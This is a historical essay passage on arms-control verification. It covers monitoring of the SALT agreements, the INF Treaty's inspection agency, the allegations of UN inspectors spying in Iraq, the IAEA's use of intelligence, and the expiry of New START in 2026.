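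Secrecy within the Soviet government makes the question harder to answer. Helms said that only a few members of the Soviet delegation knew facts about their own weapons that every American delegate knew. When Smith described some Soviet missiles at one meeting, the Soviet delegates raised their eyebrows and took notes. By keeping even basic information from some of the negotiators, the armed forces would have gained considerable influence over what the delegation could offer. That may help explain why the final terms disturbed the military so little.

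## Monitoring disputes and the fate of SALT II, 1972 to 1986

The agreements of May 1972 made the American intelligence agencies responsible for detecting possible violations. In 1973 analysts saw the Soviet Union building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at a number of missile sites. If these were meant to hold missiles, they would violate the Interim Agreement's freeze on new silos.

### How a suspicion reached the Soviet Union

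The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing, describes how the US government handled such a suspicion. Analysts compared the evidence with the terms of the agreements. If they saw a possible problem, a working group from the intelligence and policy agencies reviewed it and drew up options. The group reported to Henry Kissinger's Verification Panel, and later to the committee that replaced it under President Carter. If the president decided to raise the matter, an American commissioner took it to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to make sure nobody revealed how the United States had obtained its information.

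The Soviet side said the new silos were hardened launch control posts. Later intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.

The commission sometimes gave the analysts information they had missed. The Soviet Union had to dismantle older launchers in exchange for any submarine missile launchers beyond 740. In 1975 American analysts expected it to report that it was six over that number. It reported 23, and the analysts found that the Soviet figure was right. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had failed to dismantle 41 old launchers within the four months allowed by the commission's rules. It admitted this before the United States could complain, and agreed to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the senators that this was the only clear violation he knew of. He said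 it broke the commission's rules on dismantling, but he did not believe that the Soviet Union ever had too many working launchers.

The United States had to answer complaints too. Its crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked, and from 1973 they used much larger ones, about 2,700 square feet. The Soviet Union objected that these hid the silos from its satellites. The United States denied concealing anything, but cut the size of the shelters almost in half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said the commission spent about equal time on each side's compliance complaints because the Soviet delegates insisted on it.

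Both men were defending a body they had run, but it did change Soviet behaviour in at least one important case. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar belonging to the SA-5, the anti-aircraft missile that had divided Washington during the first talks, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing anti-aircraft radars for missile defence. When the United States raised the matter in early 1975, the Soviet delegates denied any such test and added that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or measurement. The Americans had made the same exception in their own 1972 statement. Even so, the activity stopped soon after the United States raised it.

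### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

The longest argument was about telemetry from missile tests. Engineers use this data to learn how a missile performed, and eavesdroppers can do the same. Readings of fuel flow, for example, help analysts calculate a missile's range, launch weight and throw weight, which is roughly the weight of warheads and related equipment it can carry. If the testing state encrypts the signal, its own engineers can still read it but foreign analysts may not be able to.

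Throw weight was one of the Pentagon's main concerns. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger (1973 to 1975) feared that large Soviet missiles with several accurate warheads each could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Kissinger and his staff preferred to bargain over numbers of launchers and warheads, which they thought the Soviet Union was more likely to accept. An agreement closer to the Pentagon's view would increase the United States' need for telemetry to check compliance.

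The Space Review reports that in October 1969, before the first talks opened, an American working group on verification already wanted a better definition of a ban on suppressing telemetry. But the 1972 agreements included only a general rule against concealment, and satellites could count launchers without telemetry. In July 1979 the State Department said that encoding test data would violate the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification, but that the United States did not believe it had.

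SALT II, which Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, made telemetry much more important. The treaty used launch weight and throw weight to distinguish light missiles from heavy ones. It also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, so analysts had to judge whether a missile being tested was new or a modified old one.

In July 1978, while the two sides were negotiating these limits, the Soviet Union heavily encrypted the telemetry from a test of its largest missile, the SS-18. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, wanted the treaty to rule out encryption on that scale. In December, American negotiators asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to accept that repeating it would violate the treaty, and he refused.

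The final text let each side encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. Suppose a missile sends 50 streams of data and encrypts 40 of them. The encryption is legal if analysts can work out the missile's throw weight from the other ten, but it is a violation if they need fuel-flow readings that are among the 40. The testing state cannot be sure which streams the other side needs, because it does not know what the other side can already intercept or measure by other means.

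Graybeal defended this vagueness. A list of the data that had to stay open would have shown the Soviet Union which data American stations could pick up and which they lacked. It might also have encouraged Soviet engineers to design around the list. A general rule let the United States challenge any practice that worried it. He warned that even discussing telemetry in the commission could lead the Americans down a "slippery slope" towards revealing their sources.

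In the 1980s the vagueness put the United States at a disadvantage. The Reagan administration said that Soviet encryption had become extensive enough to impede verification. Soviet officials replied that the treaty allowed encryption, and asked the Americans to specify which data they needed. The administration refused, for the reason Graybeal had given. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether the Soviet Union was violating the treaty or exercising a right it had negotiated.

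The American position also had a legal weakness. Harris pointed out in *Breakout*, a draft study from about 1977 by the research organisation RAND, that the 1972 agreements prohibited concealment only where it impeded verification of their own provisions. A state could hide anything else, including weapons research that mattered more to the military balance than the number of silos.

### Evidence that officials could not use

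The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had also feared exposing a source when a Soviet radar near Moscow illuminated an American signals satellite. It therefore opposed a protest, even though the non-interference clause of the ABM Treaty seemed to cover the case.

A protest might have failed anyway. Harris noted that the clause protected satellites only while they were verifying the agreement, and the same satellites also helped the armed forces choose targets and prepare for battle. Soviet lawyers had long distinguished peaceful observation from espionage, so Moscow could have replied that the satellite was spying and was therefore not protected.

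In other cases officials found ways around the problem, as when they raised the SA-5 radar without revealing how they knew about it. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect a source had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint, and that in an emergency it could always publish photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis. But he was speaking of complaints that reached the commission, and officials could disagree about whether to make one at all, as they did over the radar near Moscow.

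Secrecy may have helped deter cheating, because Soviet planners could not know what the Americans would miss. But it also made the treaty harder to defend at home. Senator Edmund Muskie told the witnesses that voters would sooner believe a specific charge of cheating than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with it. Graybeal thought that if public confidence and secrecy conflicted, secrecy should usually take priority.

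### The loss of the Iran stations

The CIA had two listening stations in northern Iran that collected telemetry from missiles launched at Tyuratam, the main Soviet test site. They were close enough to pick up signals from early in a flight. The Iranian revolution closed both by March 1979, three months before Carter signed SALT II.

The administration then gave two estimates of how long recovery would take, which seemed contradictory because they covered different things. Turner told senators in a closed session, according to press reports in April, that the United States could not fully replace the stations until 1984, a date that covered everything they had collected. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that the United States could recover enough to verify SALT II in about a year.

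Supporters of SALT II argued that monitoring the treaty required less information than military planning did. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote that a treaty monitor needs to know only whether a missile breaks a limit, while a military planner wants to know everything about it. The United States also had radars in Turkey and the Pacific to supplement the ships, aircraft and satellites that followed Soviet tests, and each system made up for some of the others' weaknesses.

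The argument was valid within limits, but those other systems could not all collect the same data. A ship in the Pacific can track a warhead's arrival but not the first minutes of its flight. Encryption of missile data made the loss worse, since it made well-placed stations less useful. Senator John Glenn, a former astronaut, was so concerned about the lost stations that he would not commit to supporting the treaty.

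### What the Senate's investigators found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave the most careful public judgement on monitoring in October 1979, in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (1979). The committee found that, as long as Soviet practices did not change, the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-to-moderate confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were far harder to monitor, but it could still monitor most of them with high to moderate confidence. For a few provisions, its confidence was low. These ratings measured how uncertain the monitoring was, not whether an undetected violation would matter militarily.

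The committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit every ambiguity in the treaty and to continue nearly all its existing concealment. It also found that the Standing Consultative Commission worked when the United States pressed its case. It noted that Soviet concealment had stopped expanding after the Americans complained. Overall, it concluded that the treaty would make monitoring easier, because without it the Soviet Union could hide whatever it liked.

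The finding helped to answer senators who feared that SALT II would leave the United States blind, but it did not endorse the treaty, since a treaty can be easy to monitor and still be a bad bargain. The committee also said that some parts of the reconnaissance system were fragile and that the system needed back-ups. It recommended "a very high budget priority" for collecting and analysing intelligence.

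### Whether adequate verification excused cheating

The Carter administration defended SALT II by the usual standard of adequate verification, which was concerned only with militarily significant violations. Critics thought this standard allowed the Soviet Union to cheat on a small scale. They also suspected that officials would call any violation they discovered insignificant.

Melvin Laird, who as defence secretary in 1972 had made his support for SALT conditional on funding for new weapons, was among the most prominent critics. He wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal thought that Laird had exaggerated considerably, and knew of no case in which the Soviet Union had violated the SALT agreements themselves.

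A more careful criticism appeared in *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), another RAND study, commissioned by the government's arms control agency. It concerned "breakout", a rapid deployment of weapons that would change the strategic balance. Robert Perry thought the early preparations would be small, slow and hard to interpret, so conclusions drawn from them would be unclear. A government that waited for proof of a significant violation might therefore get it too late. Perry considered a breakout attempt unlikely, but he doubted that American satellites could give enough warning and suggested that future agreements might have to include on-site inspection.

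Milburn and Watman replied that the purpose of verification was to protect the United States. This required a high enough chance of timely discovery to deter breaches that mattered, but not the detection of every trivial one. The evidence did not have to meet a court's standard of proof. If it made American officials uneasy, they could demand an explanation and treat an evasive answer as further evidence.

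They supported this with a calculation. To deploy a new type of missile secretly, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of detecting each stage, the chance that all four would escape was

(1 − 0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. They believed that the real chance of detection was much better than even, and that a new weapon took at least ten years from research to deployment.

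The calculation treats the four stages as independent, but they may not be. A method of concealment that worked at one stage might also work at the next, and in the extreme case the chance of escaping detection would stay at 50 per cent. Extra copies of an existing missile would not need development or testing, so on the same assumptions the chance of hiding them would be 25 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest for new missiles, which need many visible flight tests.

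The disagreement was partly about how much cheating would matter, so better satellites could not settle it. Graybeal explained that people who thought a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack could tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about Soviet missiles, while those who feared that a modest Soviet advantage might tempt Moscow to strike could tolerate very little.

Glenn raised a different problem. He doubted that an administration spending heavily to promote the treaty would be eager to report major violations soon after winning approval. Graybeal answered that officials who believed in the treaty had the most reason to raise problems early, before suspicion destroyed it. Both incentives were real. An official who had to defend the treaty for years might think as Graybeal did, but one facing an election might well prefer to wait.

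### Support for the treaty or for satellites

Hans Mark, who ran the NRO from 1977 to 1979, said he ended its run of flat budgets by presenting large new reconnaissance programmes as essential to SALT. It was a good time to ask for money because the administration needed to convince the Senate that it could monitor the treaty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called for more funding two years after he arrived, which shows that the argument also persuaded legislators.

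Mark's success does not show that the treaty shaped what the NRO built. Perry found that in more than 15 years of satellite reconnaissance, the United States had never designed a system specifically to verify a treaty. He thought promising technology and the agencies' preferences had determined what they built. The new satellites were more capable and lasted longer than the early ones, but he estimated that they cost about ten times as much to develop and 20 times as much to build and operate. There were fewer of them and almost no spares. A programme designed for verification would probably have put more weight on unbroken coverage, because a state planning to cheat could exploit a gap.

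The benefits did not reach every agency equally. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the National Security Agency's own history, Johnson (1998) records that the agency, which intercepts foreign communications and other signals, lost staff, sites and funding through much of the 1970s, while the superpowers were negotiating both SALT agreements. Johnson credits Carter with first halting the decline in the fortunes of American intelligence, after Carter came to value what the White House called "technical intelligence". The largest increases came under Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II. An agency that wanted better collection systems could therefore do well whether or not the Senate approved the treaty.

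None of this means that intelligence officials opposed SALT II. Turner's effort to restrict encryption shows that the CIA had a practical interest in the treaty's terms, because a stricter rule would have made its work easier. But Graybeal, who spent many years at the CIA, wanted the agency to stay neutral, as Helms had, because otherwise nobody would trust its judgements. The CIA's stake gave it reasons to ask for clear rules, protection from concealment and more money, but the available evidence does not show that it made the agency an advocate for the treaty.

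The armed forces again divided over the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called SALT II a modest but useful step and pressed for new weapons alongside it. General Edward Rowny, whom Senator Henry Jackson had chosen to represent them at the talks, retired and testified against the treaty. He used the detailed knowledge he had gained in the negotiations to attack its terms.

The Senate never voted on SALT II, so we cannot know whether the agencies' assurances about monitoring would have won enough votes. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the treaty in the late summer of 1979, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. Both governments said they would observe the treaty's limits anyway.

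### Findings held back and findings overstated

In the 1970s, critics accused the government of hiding Soviet violations to protect its relations with Moscow. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found some support for this. In some cases, intelligence on possible violations was temporarily withheld from executive branch officials who needed it, though the published findings give no names. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, and other critics blamed Kissinger, who chaired the panel that reviewed compliance questions while he was also trying to negotiate the next agreement. Whatever his motives, this was a bad arrangement because it let a negotiator influence who saw evidence that might hurt the negotiations.

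A slow response can have causes other than a cover-up. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the commission until early 1975. The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11, the light missile it replaced, and American officials had hoped that SALT would prevent such a change. Raymond McCrory, who led the CIA's support staff for SALT, said that analysts needed time to work out the SS-19's volume. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the issue.

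The SS-19 did not violate the 1972 agreement. The Soviet delegation had refused to define a heavy missile, so the Americans announced their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Some officials then gave Congress the impression that the announcement would restrain Moscow. When the SS-19 appeared, senators felt deceived. Critics who said Moscow had broken the agreement "as presented to Congress" had a point, but the fault lay mainly with the officials who had oversold it.

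Analysts could also clear the Soviet Union of a popular charge. In 1975 press reports suggested that it had used lasers to blind American satellites. After studying the incidents, the government concluded that the satellites had seen large fires along broken gas pipelines.

In the 1980s critics complained that officials exaggerated Soviet violations. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a list of Soviet violations and probable violations, including telemetry encryption, a second new type of missile, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and underground nuclear tests above the agreed 150-kiloton limit.

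The charges varied in strength. The radar violated the ABM Treaty, as the Soviet government admitted in 1989. The charge about nuclear tests was much weaker. In 1986 the CIA changed its method of estimating the size of Soviet explosions from seismic readings, which lowered the estimates. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the readings consistent with Soviet observance of the limit. On encryption, the administration could show that the Soviet Union was hiding a great deal of data, but it could not show, at least in public, that it needed those data to verify compliance.

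The clearest problems arose after analysts had finished their work, when political leaders decided who would see a doubtful finding and how confidently to describe it. The evidence does not show that intelligence agencies invented or suppressed findings to suit their stake in monitoring. An agency with a monitoring role could limit these problems by recording its uncertainty and reporting to more than one audience. Congress had no permanent intelligence committees when most of the disputes over the first agreements began. By 1979 it had one in each house, and the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had accepted a duty to keep the Senate's committee informed about SALT II. But that committee still did not receive the minutes of the working group that prepared options for which complaints to raise.

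In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations as a main reason. That November the US Air Force put into service one more bomber equipped with cruise missiles than SALT II allowed.

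## Military inspectors, and spying under cover of inspection, 1987 to 2026

In December 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total. It also let each side inspect the other's missile bases, depots and factories. The United States had been asking for on-site inspections for more than 30 years.

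As of 1987, the United States had carried out only one on-site inspection, under a European agreement on military exercises. The official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), says the United States and the Soviet Union could conduct more than 340 in the new treaty's first year. American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe.

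### The On-Site Inspection Agency

On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Under its charter, the agency would inspect Soviet sites and manage Soviet inspections of American ones. Early estimates suggested this would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

The departments with the most reason to worry about inspections each helped run the agency. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat on the committee that oversaw it. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency appointed the principal deputy, a diplomat who had helped negotiate the treaty. The State Department nominated the deputy for international negotiations, and the FBI chose the deputy for counterintelligence.

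Many of the staff had spent their careers watching the Soviet armed forces or preparing to fight them. The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been a military attaché in Moscow and had led the US Military Liaison Mission, whose members toured East Germany observing Soviet troops. In *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a memoir published by Truthdig, the former inspector Scott Ritter recalls that many veterans of the mission joined the agency. Some had been serving in the mission in 1985, when a Soviet sentry shot dead one of its officers, Major Arthur Nicholson. Other early inspectors came from the units that operated the American missiles the treaty would destroy.

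Neither government pretended that these inspectors were neutral. They worked for the Pentagon, and Soviet officials knew that they would report what they saw.

The agency gave some officers a career in carrying out arms agreements. It grew to 760 people by 1994 as governments signed further treaties on strategic missiles, chemical weapons and observation flights, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. But it was created after the INF Treaty was signed, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon accepted that treaty. Harahan, the agency's own historian, praises the soldiers on both sides as "effective, professional agents of change", but he is judging how they did the work, which is little evidence of whether it changed their views.

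### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The hardest place to monitor was a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike, and both travelled on trucks. The Moscow Times (2012) explains that the Americans had to be sure nobody was smuggling an SS-20 out of the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. Satellites could not check this because they could not see into closed railway wagons.

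The treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, day and night, for between three and 13 years. The Americans at Votkinsk watched the gate, patrolled the perimeter and inspected wagons that might hold a banned missile, but had no right to tour the workshops. They could tell whether SS-20s were leaving, which was what mattered, while seeing little of how the plant built its other missiles.

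CargoScan, a machine that X-rayed the wagons as they left, caused a serious argument in early 1990, when Soviet officials objected to how it would operate. According to the chapters of Harahan's history that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the two sides settled the matter by changing the equipment and procedures without weakening the checks that the treaty allowed. The machine was working by the end of March.

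Soviet inspectors watched a factory at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made motors for the Pershing II missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that a 22-man team arrived on 2 July 1988. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so American officers who made life difficult for the Soviet team could expect the American team at Votkinsk to suffer.

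The On-Site Inspection Agency had to protect secrets at Magna as well as uncover them at Votkinsk. It rehearsed with mock inspections in the spring of 1988. The treaty specified which airports inspectors could enter through and what equipment they could carry, and escorts stayed with them throughout. According to another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists, Lajoie told reporters in Utah that the escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Congress later endorsed the agency's place in the Pentagon, partly because the sites open to Soviet inspectors belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors (Justia, *Section 2595a*).

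Putting both duties in one agency probably made its demands more reasonable, because an officer who wanted a closer look at a Soviet wagon had to consider whether Hercules would object to the same request from Soviet inspectors.

The inspections did what the treaty required, and the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. According to a tally published by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, in addition to keeping a permanent watch at the two factories. In October 1998 the Pentagon merged it into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which also took over the programme for dismantling Soviet weapons. INF monitoring at the factory gates ended on 31 May 2001, according to a DTRA newsletter, though Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later treaty.

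The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The right to inspect had expired 18 years earlier, so neither side could send a team to settle the question.

### What intelligence services gave the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, took charge of the nuclear part. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM could search any site without notice, but it had no permanent staff and borrowed its experts from governments.

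Iraq hid weapons and documents, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service to find them. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew, and supplied satellite pictures. TIME reported in 1999 that at least 40 other countries had contributed, according to UNSCOM's second chairman, Richard Butler. Russia sent a senior KGB officer. UN resolutions called on governments to help, so none of this was improper.

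In 1995 an Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected and described how Iraq hid its weapons. UNSCOM then decided to listen in on the units hiding them. Ritter, by then a UN inspector, persuaded Israel to provide commercial radio scanners. UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the missions in 1996, and inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The analysis took too long to help inspectors catch anyone in the act, but it taught them how the Iraqis hid things.

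The units that moved the weapons also guarded Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also learn about his personal security. Ekeus said that he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the scanners with hidden automatic devices that relayed signals by satellite to the National Security Agency. TIME reported that officers of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had entered Iraq as part of an UNSCOM team to install the devices. The United States would share the results only with Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and UNSCOM could no longer tell what the Americans were leaving out.

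### What Washington confirmed and what it did not

The story broke in January 1999. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, reported for The Boston Globe that American agencies had used the UN as cover to spy on Saddam's security forces. American officials then confirmed part of this to the Washington Post, whose article of 8 January is reproduced by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. They acknowledged the radio monitoring and said that Washington had passed on whatever was relevant to UNSCOM's work but had kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. They called this a bonus from a legitimate operation.

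Accounts differed on why the United States took control in 1998. Ritter, who resigned that August, said the Americans "bullied their way in" and gave nothing back. American officials replied that the portable scanners had endangered inspectors' lives, and that the United States had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Butler denied handing any UN operation to the Americans.

No one established whether the intercepts helped to choose bombing targets. In December 1998 American and British air strikes hit the headquarters of several organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. Officials conceded to TIME that the recordings could have provided details on possible targets, but said they had been of only moderate use. The White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam.

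A graver allegation followed on 2 March 1999, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video-monitoring system in 1996 to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out two differences from the operation Washington had confirmed: UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the information they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and State Department would not comment directly. Butler, Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of such an operation.

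CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarised Ritter's claim that an inspection team with nine CIA officers was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

Iraq had ended the inspections before these reports appeared. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the UN withdrew its staff just before the December air strikes. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. Iraq had always called the inspectors spies, and one of its ambassadors now said the accusations proved its grievances were justified, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. China, France and Russia already wanted a less confrontational system. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the affair might have fatally undermined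 UNSCOM's credibility.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq's resistance would probably have kept them out for some of that time anyway. The loss was still serious, because UNSCOM had largely succeeded and there were no inspectors in Iraq during those years to show it. A UN panel had concluded in March 1999 that most of the banned programmes were gone, and American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

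### How the atomic energy agency uses intelligence

The IAEA already employed specialists in uranium enrichment and plutonium, so it could staff its inspections in Iraq largely with its own employees. Its statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. But before 1991 its inspectors mostly checked the materials that states declared, and they had missed a secret Iraqi enrichment programme, so the agency needed outside leads as much as UNSCOM did.

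The International Atomic Energy Agency openly used American intelligence in North Korea. The agency's own plutonium samples did not match what the North Koreans had declared. In February 1993 its director, Hans Blix, showed the governing board American satellite photographs of two places where the missing evidence might be, and the agency demanded access. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. American intelligence had shown the agency where to look, but the agency's case also rested on its own staff's measurements.

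Independent staff can also reject a bad tip. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, even though the American government had been citing the allegation in its case against Iraq.

Blix brought the same caution to UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. In the Arms Control Association's 2000 interview *Anticipating Inspections*, he acknowledged press reports that intelligence organisations were watching Iraqi purchases, and added, "we have nothing to substantiate that".

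Employing its own inspectors has not protected the IAEA from suspicion. Iranian officials have long accused it of leaking the names of nuclear scientists to hostile intelligence services, though nobody has publicly proved this. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. A government that has just been bombed may care little about who employs the inspectors.

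### Rules for keeping inspection apart from spying

The UN tried to apply the lesson in UNMOVIC's rules. National intelligence services could give the commission information but could expect none in return. The United Nations' *UNMOVIC* notes that the commission's staff were UN employees. Iraqi oil revenue paid for their work. The March 1999 panel had also recommended using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions.

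The rule about employment addresses inspectors' loyalty, which was only part of what went wrong. Lynch reported that UNSCOM's inspectors had already signed contracts promising never to reveal their findings to their governments. That promise was useless once a hidden device could send signals straight to an American agency. An international inspectorate also has to control its instruments and see everything they record. The INF Treaty dealt with this by listing the permitted equipment and letting the host examine it on arrival.

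National inspectors do not need to be neutral if everyone knows whom they serve. The former intelligence officers at Votkinsk caused no scandal, because the treaty limited where they could go and Soviet escorts went with them. UNSCOM, by contrast, asked Iraq for almost unlimited access on the understanding that it was working only for the UN.

Even strict rules would not have solved the problem of Iraq's shared radio frequencies. Ritter said his team threw away anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety, but Iraq could hardly rely on that. An inspectorate may sometimes have to give up a useful source because nobody can separate the evidence it needs from the secrets it has no right to collect.

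Because one-way sharing gives an intelligence service nothing in return, the service also has less reason to offer its best information and may pass on only what suits its government. The IAEA can check the tips it receives, but it cannot know what the service has withheld.

### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was New START, which took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted the objects on top that would carry them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) describes. The host could cover each object, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were built. Russia no longer had to admit inspectors to the gate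 of its Votkinsk missile plant, but it had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left.

Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, says in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that the inspections helped American intelligence to understand Russia's forces and Russian intelligence to understand America's. The two sides also exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year.

The system broke down despite that shared interest, as Edward Ifft describes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). Both governments agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States was ready to resume in 2022, Russia refused. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, citing the war in Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its own data.

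New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification, but Washington never formally answered. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, RFE/RL reported. Russia's foreign ministry said neither side was bound by any of the treaty's obligations, according to TASS (2026).

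Those obligations included the non-interference clause, which one treaty or another had contained since 1972. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests still includes similar wording, but it covers only the monitoring of tests. The lapse removes an agreed rule against attacking satellites, though it does not mean that either side has begun to do so. The same satellites can provide early warning of a nuclear strike, so if one suddenly stops working, analysts may suspect that an attack has begun.

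As in the 1970s, each country's satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers more easily than warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that American officials used national technical means, not inspections, to judge that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. It treats this as a sign of how capable those systems are. But "may" expresses the kind of doubt that inspectors used to reduce, and Ifft thinks the ability to monitor deployed warheads is getting worse without them.

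This uncertainty can be good for military budgets. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the New START talks, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates would widen and commanders would "probably ask for more stuff". An inspection system can therefore help the intelligence agencies while depriving other parts of the defence establishment of an argument for money.

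Expertise is declining too. Elliott warned that experienced inspectors and negotiators are no longer training their successors. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, wants DTRA's specialists on any future negotiating team.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing on-site visits with satellite monitoring. States would open silo doors when satellites pass overhead and display the objects on top of their missiles for cameras to count. Such a display would not show whether the objects were real warheads or decoys, but it could set an upper limit on the number of warheads. The plan also depends on restoring the promise not to interfere with satellite monitoring.

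For now, the United States and Russia notify each other of some missile launches. Lenta.ru (2026) reported that in August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least a day's notice of all long-range missile and space launches, and that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as unrealistic. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards new limits.

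## The Nunn–Lugar programme in the Pentagon budget, 1991 to 2026

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed its own missiles while American inspectors watched. In December 1991, four months after a failed coup against Gorbachev, the country that had done this work broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, puts the total at 30,000 nuclear weapons, plus some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons.

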